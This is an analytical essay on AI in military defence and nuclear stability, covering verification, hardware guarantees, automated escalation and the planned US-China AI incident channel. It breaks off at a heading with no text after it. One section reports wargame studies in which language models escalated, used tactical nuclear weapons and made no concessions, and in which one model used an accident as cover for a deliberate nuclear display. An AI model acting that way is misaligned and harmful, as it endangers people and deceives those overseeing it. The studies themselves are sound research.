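Software defenders can change what attackers face by rewriting a weak program or replacing it with one that has been proved correct. Military defenders, however, have to work within the laws of physics, and no proof can cover every way an army might attack.

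The companies also faced little organised opposition while they prepared. Attackers could look for the same flaws, but they had no practical way to stop Mozilla from repairing its browser. A state that builds a missile shield can't count on others not to interfere.

The slow pace of repair is more likely to carry over to physical defence, where it would probably be worse. Linux's maintainers needed time even for patches that AI had already written. A military planner could use AI to find every gap in a country's air defences within hours, but closing them would still take interceptors, radars and trained crews.

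## Whether a rival can tell defence from preparation for attack

Repairing a country's web browsers is unlikely to alarm other countries. Interceptors, radars and drones are more worrying, because outsiders may be unable to tell whether they are for defence or attack. Suppose two powers each have 990 units of arms for defence and 10 for attack, as in the earlier example of joint defence. If each can tell which of the other's units are for attack, its defences outnumber them by 99 to one. If neither can, each has to prepare for an attack by all 1,000 units, and the ratio falls to about one to one.

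The powers don't need a perfect check. If inspectors can confirm that 900 of a rival's 1,000 units are useful only for defence, a power with 990 defensive units outnumbers the remaining 100 by almost ten to one. If it takes three defensive units to stop each attacking one, that power can tolerate up to 330 doubtful units.

### Equipment with two uses

Very little military equipment is useful only for defence. Satellite cameras that give warning of an invasion can also find the invader's missile launchers. The same software can plan operations on either side of a border, and a drone that guards one base can bomb another. Even interceptors can be used to attack, as when Russia fired S-300 air-defence missiles at ground targets in Ukraine in 2022.

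In *Dual Use Deception*, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe examine how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply it is integrated into the wider economy. War on the Rocks contrasts missile silos, which are large, fixed and visible from space, with fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons and whose owners may have trade secrets to protect. An interceptor battery is more like a silo. Planning software is harder to check than a fermenter because it can run on the same computers as ordinary business programs.

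When defence is hard to tell from preparation for attack, inspectors can compensate by looking more closely, but they may then learn things that would help an attacker. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) cites Vaynman and Coe, who consider this trade-off the main obstacle to arms control.

Software can also change between inspections. The New START nuclear treaty, now expired, allowed each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year, but a government could change the software in a whole fleet of drones the night after inspectors left.

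Nuclear inspectors could use physical measurements. For example, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but permitted the SS-25, which looked just like it from the outside. Inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). No comparable measurement reveals what an AI system will do, and methods for examining a model's inner workings do not yet convince experts in general.

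### The ABM Treaty and Reagan's offer

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union avoided part of the problem by limiting missile defences, whatever their purpose. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each country two sites with at most 100 interceptors each, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos. A 1974 amendment reduced this to one site per country. As long as neither side could protect its cities, both remained exposed to retaliation, so neither could gain by striking first or needed more missiles to overcome the other's defences.

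The treaty also used location as evidence of purpose. Early-warning radars can help guide interceptors, so new ones had to stand at the edge of the country and face outwards. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large Soviet radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space, but that didn't make the site legal, because the radar was in the wrong place. Although the location test was simple, the Soviet government didn't admit the violation until 1989.

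Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative threatened to end this arrangement. Four days after Reagan announced it in March 1983, the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, said it would look defensive only to laymen. He pointed out that the United States was improving its offensive missiles at the same time, and argued that the shield was part of an attempt to deprive the Soviet Union of the ability to retaliate.

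Reagan offered to share the technology. At their summit in Reykjavik in 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev replied that he couldn't take the offer seriously, because the Americans wouldn't even share oil-drilling equipment, machine tools or dairy machinery. The talks broke down over Gorbachev's demand that work on the shield stay in the laboratory for ten years. He had good reason to doubt the offer even if Reagan was sincere. A later president could have withdrawn it, and the United States would probably have had a working shield first.

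### Russia, China and Golden Dome

The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. In 2018 President Putin presented a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-armed underwater drone, both able to get round missile defences, and described Russia's new weapons as a response to the US withdrawal. Golden Dome goes much further than the defences the United States was planning in 2002.

On 20 May 2026 Russia and China said in a joint statement that Golden Dome was an obvious threat to strategic stability. According to The Straits Times' *Russia and China scold the United States over 'Golden Dome' plans*, they objected to its aim of destroying all types of missiles at every stage of flight "and before they are launched". They also said that limits on offensive and defensive weapons should be linked.

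The objection about destroying missiles before launch has some basis. Trump's order of January 2025 called for the ability to defeat missile attacks before launch, and a country could also use such weapons to start a war. RIA Novosti's *Гатилов усомнился в оборонительном характере "Золотого купола"* (2026) reports that Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva, raised the same point in August, saying that the shield includes offensive capabilities. Armed satellites add to the ambiguity, because an interceptor that can hit an accelerating missile could probably also hit another country's satellite, which follows a predictable path.

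In October Russia and Belarus issued a joint statement at the UN that opposed placing weapons in space and mentioned Golden Dome (Vesti's *Россия и Белоруссия выступают против милитаризации в космосе*). Later that month a Russian foreign ministry official, Konstantin Vorontsov, told a UN committee that the project would put weapons in orbit very soon, according to RIA Novosti's *США планируют развернуть в космосе средства поражения, заявили в МИД* (2026). Russia is not a neutral judge, since American officials said in 2024 that it was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon.

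How either country has responded is less clear. China's nuclear build-up and Russia's new weapons both began before Trump ordered the shield, so they can't simply be reactions to it. Neither government has shown much interest in modest forms of openness. In August, 41 countries led by the United States called for advance notice of ballistic missile launches. RuNews24's *«Политический спектакль»* (2026) reports that China dismissed the proposal as political theatre, while Russia asked for a detailed explanation. In the May statement, Russia supported China's refusal to join any American-Russian nuclear talks.

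### Inspecting an interceptor battery

A dispute over American missile-defence sites in Romania and Poland shows what an inspection would have to prove. The sites have launchers of the kind that fire Tomahawk cruise missiles from American ships, and Russia complained for years that the sites could be used to attack it. In early 2022, a few weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States offered to discuss a way for Russia to confirm that the sites held no Tomahawks, in return for similar access to two Russian bases.

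Structured transparency would let a rival tell defence from preparation for attack while hiding as much else as possible. Drexler's *Security without Dystopia* describes the main tools, which could work as follows for a country with ten batteries of 40 launch tubes each.

- **Redaction.** Inspectors could see a missile's size and shape but not its sensors. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how New START inspectors counted warheads under a soft cover that hid their design.
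- **Limits on queries.** Inspectors could choose a tube and ask only whether it holds an approved interceptor. A fixed number of questions would stop them from working out how many missiles are ready to fire. If 20 of the 400 tubes hold ground-attack missiles, 20 random checks have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one, and 60 checks have a 96 per cent chance.
- **Time windows.** Cameras could record every tube but release the pictures two days later, so that the rival can't use them to locate and bomb a mobile battery. The delay has to be shorter than the time the owner needs to reload its batteries for an attack.
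- **Permission from several parties.** Opening the full recording could require digital keys from both governments and a neutral body.
- **Automated pattern detection.** An AI system in a sealed computer could compare the recordings with maintenance logs and test flights. It would report only signs of forbidden use, such as a test that ended at a target on the ground.

Both sides also have to trust the data. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020) treats verifying inputs and verifying outputs as separate problems. For inputs, the cameras have to show the real battery. For outputs, the owner must be unable to alter or suppress an alarm. Somebody has to oversee the sealed computer, and an overseer who sees everything could misuse the information. *Exploring Relevance of Data Privacy Enhancing Tech for AI Gov Use Cases* calls this the recursive oversight problem. Drexler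 accepts that such large systems would be complex, could fail in more ways and would have to earn trust.

These checks could rule out hidden Tomahawks fairly well, but they are weaker against an approved interceptor that can hit ground targets after a software update, as the S-300 example suggests. A physical limit is better, because an interceptor with a range of 30 kilometres at a fixed site 200 kilometres from the border can't reach the other country whatever its software does. A rival can't get this reassurance about long-range interceptors.

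### Guarantees built into AI chips

A more ambitious proposal would make the chips enforce the limits. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a small "guarantee processor" attached to each AI chip inside a tamper-resistant casing. It could block forbidden work and issue signed statements about what the chip had done, for example that the chip had not trained a model above a certain size. Two rival blocs might each supply a processor for the same device, which would lock if the processors' outputs differed, so neither bloc would have to trust the other's design.

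For nuclear powers, Aarne and Petrie suggest "sovereignty guarantees". One version is a promise not to develop technology that would undermine another state's nuclear deterrent. An ordinary treaty could limit foreseeable technologies such as advanced missile defence. Unforeseen ones are much harder to limit, because a rival would have to monitor the country's entire research system. That might become possible if AI systems on guaranteed chips did most of the research, but the monitoring would be very intrusive.

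In another version, drones would carry chips showing that developers had trained the drones to refuse offensive missions. Aarne and Petrie call this one of the most speculative ideas in their report. An army could replace the restricted chip when war began. It is also unclear what the drone should count as defence, since a strike on missiles in enemy territory might save the defender's cities. Russia and China object to the same ambiguity in Golden Dome.

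Cryptographers have made narrower proposals. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2018) describes a system that would let a state hand over a complete but locked list of its weapons before negotiations, then reveal it one part at a time. The state could not change the locked entries later. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes a "Warhead Passport" for tracking individual warheads without exposing secrets.

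| Stage | Examples |
|---|---|
| Used under past treaties | Satellite counts of silos, inspections with covered warheads, neutron detectors |
| Components that existed by 2025 | Commercial security modules, tamper-resistant casings, open-source software and chip designs such as seL4 and OpenTitan |
| Designed, but not part of a treaty | Cryptographic escrow, the Warhead Passport, the general layout of the guarantee processor |
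| Only proposed | A casing that rival powers would both trust, drones that refuse to attack, proof that AI research won't undermine nuclear deterrents |

The chip guarantees would also need inspectors in the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest examining one finished device in every thousand. If a country tried to slip 1,000 compromised devices through, the inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one. They might miss a much smaller batch, and a single compromised device might be enough to steal a powerful model.

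### Two shields at unequal speeds

Even with perfect inspections, two countries could make each other less safe while building their shields. In the earlier example, a surprise attack destroys 250 of a rival's 300 single-warhead missiles, and each interceptor stops one warhead. The same is true here, but now both countries, A and B, have 300 missiles and are building interceptors to protect their cities.

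| Interceptors (A, B) | Warheads that hit A if A strikes first | Warheads that hit A if B fires everything first | Warheads that hit B if B strikes first | Warheads that hit B if A fires everything first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 50 | 300 | 50 | 300 |
| 50, 10 | 0 | 250 | 40 | 290 |
| 50, 50 | 0 | 250 | 0 | 250 |
| 300, 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a country hit by a first strike can still retaliate with 50 warheads. Without interceptors, whichever side strikes first suffers that retaliation. If A builds interceptors faster and has 50 to B's ten, A can escape retaliation by striking first, but B can't. Building at the same speed doesn't solve the problem, because with 50 interceptors each, either side can strike first safely but would be devastated if the other did.

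The danger comes from the surprise attack's ability to destroy missiles. If 30 warheads are enough to deter an attack and only 50 missiles would survive one, deterrence holds up to 20 interceptors. The defences are complete only at 300, so the dangerous stage lasts while each country builds the other 280, which takes 28 months at ten a month. If the missiles were so well protected that a surprise attack destroyed only 30, 270 would survive and deterrence would hold up to 240 interceptors. The dangerous stage would then shrink to 60 interceptors, or six months.

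In *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Drexler wants steps that reduce the risk all the way through. *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* sketches a transition in four stages, but doesn't say which defences should come first. The arithmetic suggests this order:

1. Before building anything, each side hands over a locked list of all its missiles, interceptors and factories, and opens entries that the other picks. If a satellite later finds a site that isn't on the list, the declaration was false.
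2. Both sides protect their retaliatory forces, using short-range interceptors around missile fields far from any city. They also limit the weapons best suited to destroying those forces. The United States used its one ABM site to defend missile silos in North Dakota, so there is a precedent.
3. They build city defences in equal batches, and inspectors check each batch before the next begins. Both stop at 240 interceptors.
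4. They then scrap 60 missiles each, as quickly as they can and in view of satellites, which leaves 240 missiles facing 240 interceptors.

Real interceptors miss, so the numbers would have to be several times larger, but the order would be the same. The faster builder would have to wait for the slower one at every batch. A government that expects to win the race may refuse, so the plan has the best chance while neither side is confident of winning.

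### Hidden factories and hidden discoveries

Secret development is the most serious objection to this sequence. Once both sides have 240 interceptors, a country with another 60 in hiding has a complete shield against its rival's 300 missiles. A hidden factory making one a month would need five years to build them, and if the chance of discovery is 30 per cent each year, the rival has an 83 per cent chance of finding it in time. But the fast production that would make joint defence affordable also leaves less time to catch a cheat. If an automated factory can make all 60 in a month, the chance of finding it in time is only about 3 per cent.

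Aarne and Petrie's analysis of cheating illustrates how much secrecy matters. In a simplified version, the present balance of power is worth 1 to a state, winning an AI race is worth 1.5, and defeat or catastrophe is worth nothing. If no catastrophe occurs, a state that breaks the agreement first has a 75 per cent chance of winning, which gives it an expected payoff of 1.125. About an 11 per cent chance of catastrophe is then enough to make cheating unattractive. If secret preparation raises the state's chance of winning to 95 per cent, the chance of catastrophe has to be about 30 per cent to have the same effect.

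It is harder to guard against a rival's secret discoveries than its hidden factories. Pruet and colleagues cite research that uses generative AI to look for new superconductors, which could make it practical to use many small platforms to search for submarines. Nobody has confirmed a breakthrough. If one country found a way to track submarines, the number of its rival's missiles that would survive a surprise attack might fall from 270 to 200 without any new factory or launcher. The 240 interceptors both sides had agreed on would then stop them all.

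The AI Futures Project's Plan A would have the United States and China show each other nearly all their AI research. Planned Obsolescence explains the appeal of this by describing the experience of METR, which evaluates AI models. For a recent report on risks at AI companies, METR's staff had to justify every question in advance, so they were unlikely to discover problems they hadn't thought of. A friend of the writer's compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking whether anyone knew of an unlocked door.

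Limits on queries would create the same difficulty between governments. The limits protect secrets by letting inspectors ask only about dangers that both sides have already identified. Drexler's pattern detection is meant to help, since an AI system could examine all the data and report only threats. But a government would have to give the system access to its most secret research, and its rival would have to believe that the system could recognise a weapon nobody had seen before.

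A larger safety margin is a more practical protection. If both sides stopped at 170 interceptors instead of 240, a discovery that exposed 70 more missiles would still leave 30 warheads able to get through. Keeping submarines, mobile launchers and bombers would make one discovery less likely to expose everything. The drawback is that the two countries would then be 130 interceptors short of complete defence instead of 60, and a hidden discovery could be most dangerous while they were closing that gap. Until they can check each other's research as well as factories, they would probably have to stop short of complete defence and keep some ability to retaliate.

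## How automated analysis and response affect escalation

A state that keeps nuclear weapons for retaliation has to decide whether an attack has really begun. AI can help by comparing data from many sensors and proposing responses faster than a human staff could. It can also contribute to a war that neither government intends, unlike a preventive attack, which a government chooses out of fear of its rival's lead. Such unintended escalation can start with a false warning, with pressure to act faster than people can judge, or with two automated systems reacting to each other.

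### False warnings

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the warning centre near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. Three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, and relations with Washington were very bad. Petrov told them it was a false alarm. He expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, he didn't fully trust the new satellites, and ground radar showed nothing. Investigators later concluded that the system had misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as the glow of rocket motors.

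Petrov was also right about the odds. Suppose a warning system raises one false alarm a year and a real attack comes once in 1,000 years. Even if the system never misses an attack, only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. If a second sensor wrongly confirms one false alarm in 100, a confirmed alarm is real about 9 per cent of the time. If a third sensor as good as the second also confirms it, that rises to 91 per cent.

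AI could run many such checks within seconds. But as with the search for hidden launchers, the checks must not share a weakness, and a fault in the software that combines them could affect every check. The people in charge must also be willing to doubt the result, and automation bias, the habit of trusting a computer's advice too readily, could make them less willing. Petrov already distrusted his system, which was new, but an officer whose system has been right 10,000 times would find it much harder to overrule.

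### Too little time to judge

How long leaders have depends on more than the speed of the analysis:

time to decide = time until impact − time to detect and analyse − time to send orders

A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. If detection and analysis take ten minutes and sending orders takes five, leaders have 15 minutes to decide. Software that cuts detection and analysis to four minutes gives them 21. But if the opponent acquires weapons that arrive in 15 minutes, leaders have only six minutes to decide, even with the software.

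When a decision must be made in six minutes, a large advantage in computing doesn't help much, because nobody can read a hundred extra analyses in that time. Jacobs, in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, quotes Tong Zhao of Princeton University, who expects military planners to have stronger reasons to rely on AI when time is extremely short. Zhao doesn't think any country is likely to give machines direct control of nuclear weapons soon. A more likely danger is that an officer formally makes the decision but has time only to approve what the software recommends.

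### Systems that react to each other

Automated systems can also make each other's behaviour more extreme. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by about 9 per cent and recovered most of the loss within minutes. Regulators later found that trading programs had traded rapidly with each other as prices dropped. Prices began to recover after an automatic rule paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds.

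Something similar could happen at a border. One side's software mistakes a flock of birds for drones and sends up a patrol. The other side's software detects the patrol and sends a larger one. In Jacobs' article, James Johnson of the University of Aberdeen warns that AI agents could amplify each other's responses, with potentially catastrophic results.

A simple model shows when such an exchange stops. It uses the same arithmetic as Jervis's example of arms purchases, but the replies may come minutes apart instead of years. Suppose a false signal leads one side to make a move of size 1, and each side answers every new move with one 0.8 times as large. The other side answers with 0.8, the first with 0.64, and so on. The moves on the side where it began add up to

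1 + 0.8² + 0.8⁴ + ... = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8²) ≈ 2.8

The exchange then dies out. If each side instead answers with 1.1 times the other's move, the replies grow to 1.1, 1.21 and 1.33, and keep growing without limit.

The two sides may respond with different strength. If one side answers each move with a times its size and the other with b times, the first mover's moves add up to 1 ÷ (1 − ab) times its opening move, as long as ab is below 1. A cautious side that answers with 0.8 times can therefore keep escalation limited against a rival that answers with 1.1 times, but the first mover's total still reaches 8.3 times its opening move.

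Delay, caps and human review can all limit an exchange in which each side responds at 1.1 times the strength of the other's last action. In the first three rows of the table, someone discovers the mistake after an hour and stops the exchange.

| Rule | Total on the side where it began |
|---|---|
| A reply every minute | about 1,750 |
| A reply every ten minutes | 5.4 |
| A reply every minute, none larger than 2 | 59 |
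| Reviewers on both sides, each with a 20 per cent chance of stopping the exchange before a reply | 4.4 on average |
| The same review on one side only | 31 on average |

Delay leaves the factor at 1.1 but allows fewer replies before somebody finds the mistake. A cap on each reply keeps the moves from growing indefinitely but doesn't end them. A cap on the total, beyond which a person has to give permission, would stop them. Human review lowers the average factor from 1.1 to 0.88. If only one side has reviewers, the two factors multiply to about 0.97, just below the level at which the exchange never ends. A careful government therefore still depends heavily on how its rival has set up its systems.

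Real military moves can't be measured on a single scale, and the first death or the first nuclear explosion may change a crisis completely. The model can show which precautions help, but it can't be used to estimate how likely a war is. Delay can also be dangerous, since an interceptor that waits ten minutes can't stop a drone that is five minutes away. A defender could let interceptors fire automatically over its own territory and require a person to approve any strike across the border.

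### Crises played by language models

To study how today's AI would behave in a crisis, researchers have had language models play national leaders. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), an early study of this kind, tested five models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a form of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. In each game, a single model played all eight countries for 14 turns, each representing a day. It could choose among 27 actions, from negotiating a trade agreement to launching a full nuclear attack. The games began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict, and each model played ten games from each starting point, for a total of 150.

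The researchers gave each action a score, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear attack. All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant decline in escalation over the two weeks. GPT-3.5's average score rose the most, from about 10 to 26 in the games that began peacefully. In some games, the score jumped by more than half in a single turn, with no predictable pattern. The countries also kept building up their armed forces, even though they could have disarmed.

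Nuclear attacks were rare except with GPT-4-Base, where they made up about 7 per cent of actions. Its stated reason for one attack was "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. All five models are now obsolete, and Rivera and colleagues called the work a proof of concept.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer models in a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played in pairs, leading two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. The players had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both moved at the same time, and each announced an intention that could differ from its actual move.

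At least one side made nuclear threats or displays in every game, and both sides did in 95 per cent. Press accounts have sometimes confused these figures. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026), for example, gives 95 per cent as the share of games with nuclear signalling by at least one side. The models also went much further than signalling, using tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of games. They threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. After one player used tactical weapons, its opponent de-escalated only 18 per cent of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

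The game also included accidents, which randomly replaced some moves with more extreme ones. Only the affected player knew that the change was unintended. At least one accident occurred in 86 per cent of games. The accidents came from the rules of the game, although Jacobs presents them as the models going beyond what their own reasoning supported. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, and in two of those cases an accident had turned a lesser move by GPT-5.2 into a full attack. One Claude player reasoned that its own accident gave it cover for a deliberate nuclear display.

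GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Against the other models, it lost every game without a deadline but won six of the eight with one. This fits the worry about time pressure, but the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne can't fully separate the two effects.

The rules may explain some of the violence because they rewarded escalation. The side that took the more extreme action usually gained territory, and it gained more when the difference between the two moves was larger. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes a game without that incentive, in which AI players led two nuclear powers with a border dispute. They avoided war when they could set their own goals, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Once that side had an explicit goal of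 settling the dispute on its terms, the players used nuclear weapons. Each version was run only a few times, and the players could also invent their own moves, so the experiment can't show which difference between the two games mattered.

Another possible cause is the models' training data. Rivera and colleagues suggest that scholars write more about how countries escalate than about how they back down. Whatever the cause, developers may be able to reduce the tendency, since *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports interventions that substantially reduced escalation.

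### What people do differently

Neither Payne nor Rivera and colleagues had people play the same games, so their results don't show whether AI is more dangerous than a human leader. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) offers a better comparison because it gave the same fictional crisis between the United States and China to 107 national security experts and to language models. By Payne's account, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and were strongly affected by small changes in the scenario.

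Advice from AI is a more realistic concern than AI leaders. Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds of CSIS, a research institute in Washington, tested eight models as advisers in *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*. All eight recommended more escalatory responses for the United States, Britain and France than for China and Russia. If governments followed such advice, two sides in a crisis could have quite different reply factors without knowing it.

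Someone still has to decide whether to follow an AI system's recommendation. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games held in early 2023 with players who had at least ten years of national security experience. The organisers varied how much the players knew about a rival's use of AI. This tested how people respond to an opponent's AI, not whether they would follow their own.

Panda and Reddie point out that games between language models provide data about language models, not about the human behaviour that leads to war. There were also only 21 games. Even if they were a random sample of crises, tactical nuclear use in 20 of them would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 76 to almost 100 per cent. A more useful experiment would put officers through the same crisis with and without AI advice, some of it wrong.

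### Threats that a computer would carry out

A government might also hand a decision to a machine on purpose. Thomas Schelling compared nuclear crises to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, only the other can prevent a crash. A computer that will launch automatically could have the same effect. Even the Soviet Union's Dead Hand system left the final decision to a person. If its sensors detected a nuclear explosion and it lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a bunker.

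Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested whether such a threat would work. They asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. Participants first read a vague warning, then an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon. In one version President Putin would decide whether to launch, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically. The table shows how responses to the automated threat differed from responses to the human-controlled one.

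| | 800 members of the public, 2023 | 117 members of Parliament, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry out its threat | 12 points higher | No significant difference |
| Willingness to defy the threat | 20 per cent strongly opposed, against 11 per cent | Support 9 points lower |
| Estimated chance of accidental nuclear use | 13 points higher | No significant difference |

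A second public survey of about 1,060 people left out the statement that a computer would make the final decision. Participants still found the automated threat more believable, but automation no longer had a statistically significant effect on their willingness to defy Russia. The politicians' answers are harder to explain, because they thought a launch about equally likely in both cases yet were less willing to risk it when a machine was in charge. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates for the machine, since nobody can bargain with a computer.

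These are answers to a questionnaire, and a cabinet in a real crisis would have allies, intelligence reports and much higher stakes to consider. Still, they suggest that some leaders could be tempted to automate. Schwartz and Horowitz don't recommend it. The public also became more willing to raise defence spending after an explicit nuclear threat of either kind. An automated threat is believable because no human can stop it from being carried out, but that also means no one can catch a false alarm before a launch, as Petrov did. If both sides made such threats, neither could back down.

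The Atlantic Council, another research institute in Washington, has concluded that effects on the ground drive escalation, whether or not AI is used. This is plausible for attacks that have already happened, because a government whose power station has exploded will care more about the damage than about the software that chose the target. But the British survey suggests that automation can affect escalation by itself when harm is only threatened. AI can also change how often harmful effects occur, for instance when very fast strikes lead to targeting errors.

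### How defence can buy time

Other scholars expect AI to make crises calmer. Schwartz and Horowitz cite the argument that earlier and more accurate warning would give leaders time to consider their response. The benefit would be greatest for a state that also had strong defences, because they would limit the harm if its leaders misjudged the situation at first.

A government facing an alarm like Petrov's, which reported five missiles, could fire 20 interceptors and wait to see whether anything landed, without ordering retaliation. If each interceptor hits 80 per cent of the time and failures are independent, four shots at each missile would stop all five with a probability of about 99 per cent. If the alarm was false, the government would have lost only the interceptors. It would need to warn its rival, however, because the rival's radar operators might mistake 20 rockets rising at once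 for an attack.

The same approach is much less reassuring against a large attack, since 2,000 such interceptors would have only a 45 per cent chance of stopping all of 500 missiles. Submarines that will survive any attack give a state facing that many missiles more time, because it can retaliate hours or days later and does not need to launch on a warning.

A defensive system can make the state that owns it calmer while making its rival more nervous. A rival that fears losing its ability to retaliate may have only minutes to decide whether to launch.

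The case for defence is stronger against conventional weapons and small opponents. A country that can shoot down nearly every drone in a raid can spend a week finding out who sent them, while one that expects to lose an airfield in the next wave may have to strike the most likely culprit immediately. A large resource advantage is therefore much more useful if the defender spends it on interceptors and investigation than on a system for striking back within seconds.

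### Human control and the US-China channel

The existing rules are mostly political promises. Schwartz and Horowitz note that the United States, Britain, France and China have all committed to limiting AI and automation in nuclear command. In November 2024 the American and Chinese governments reached an accord in Peru. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes it as an agreement to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The White House statement at the time was narrower, affirming the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

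A person can make the final decision to launch nuclear weapons and still rely on AI for the warning, the list of options and the estimate of how much time is left. A promise to keep that decision under human control rules out a launch by computer, but it does little about false warnings or lack of time. It also doesn't cover conventional weapons, where automated systems are more likely to encounter each other first.

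According to the Los Angeles Times, American officials went to Switzerland in 2024 for talks on a wider arrangement, hoping to set up an emergency channel for AI, but the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to export controls. The Trump administration showed little interest at first, but that changed in the spring of 2026, when the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

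After Trump met President Xi in September 2026, the two countries announced regular talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The American statement uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese one uses "AI".

On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reported remarks by the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. He said the two countries were setting up a direct channel to warn each other promptly of serious incidents. They also planned to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. A day later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described the channel as under development.

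The US and China still have to settle several details of their planned channel for AI incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says each government first has to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two must then agree on what is serious enough to pass on. He suggests that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson says an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

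A working channel would let a government tell its rival directly that a move was an accident. Players in Payne's game could make public statements, but their opponents could not check whether a move had really been accidental. A deliberate attacker would also claim an accident, so the message would be more convincing with evidence, such as the system's records or a shutdown that the other side could observe. The message would also have to arrive in time. Suppose officials need 30 minutes to understand and report an incident, and each side's system answers every move with one 1.1 times as large. If the systems reply every minute, the latest move is 17 times the size of the first when the message arrives. If they have to wait ten minutes before each reply, it is only 1.3 times as large.

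## Who commands the security system

Requiring a person to control automated weapons does not settle who that person should be. Whoever commands a security system strong enough to stop any attacker could also use it against demonstrators, an allied government or the parliament that paid for it. If the system has a hundredfold advantage over an armed gang, its advantage over an unarmed crowd is far larger.

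### The police-state objection

Critics of Drexler's 2019 report argue that his secure world would be a police state even if every part of the plan worked. Today, anyone with enough computers may build an AI system. If that freedom continued while AI became more powerful, somebody would eventually use AI to attack everyone else. The defenders would therefore have to monitor what people build and limit who could use the strongest services. The governments and companies that hold power now would run this system. One critic, who still prefers this outcome to human extinction, expects them to use it mainly to preserve their own position. Another fears that the few people with the most access would become rulers whom nobody could overthrow.

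Bostrom considered a similar problem in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do both good and harm. A black ball would be a technology that destroys the civilisation that discovers it, unless that civilisation changes how it governs itself. He imagines, for example, a world in which anybody can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

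Ordinary policing would fail in that world. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be about 8,000 such people on Earth, and police who stopped 99.9 per cent of them would miss eight. If the police also wrongly suspected one innocent person in 1,000, they would have eight million innocent suspects.

Bostrom therefore describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI examines the recordings, and officers step in when someone seems to be making a bomb. He calculates that at about $140 a person each year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. He doesn't recommend building it now, and he warns that even an unused system would be dangerous because somebody could later switch it on. But he thinks such policing might be justified if the alternative were the destruction of civilisation. It wouldn't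 restrain the governments that ran it, so he adds that some black balls would also require much stronger global governance.

### Drexler's reply

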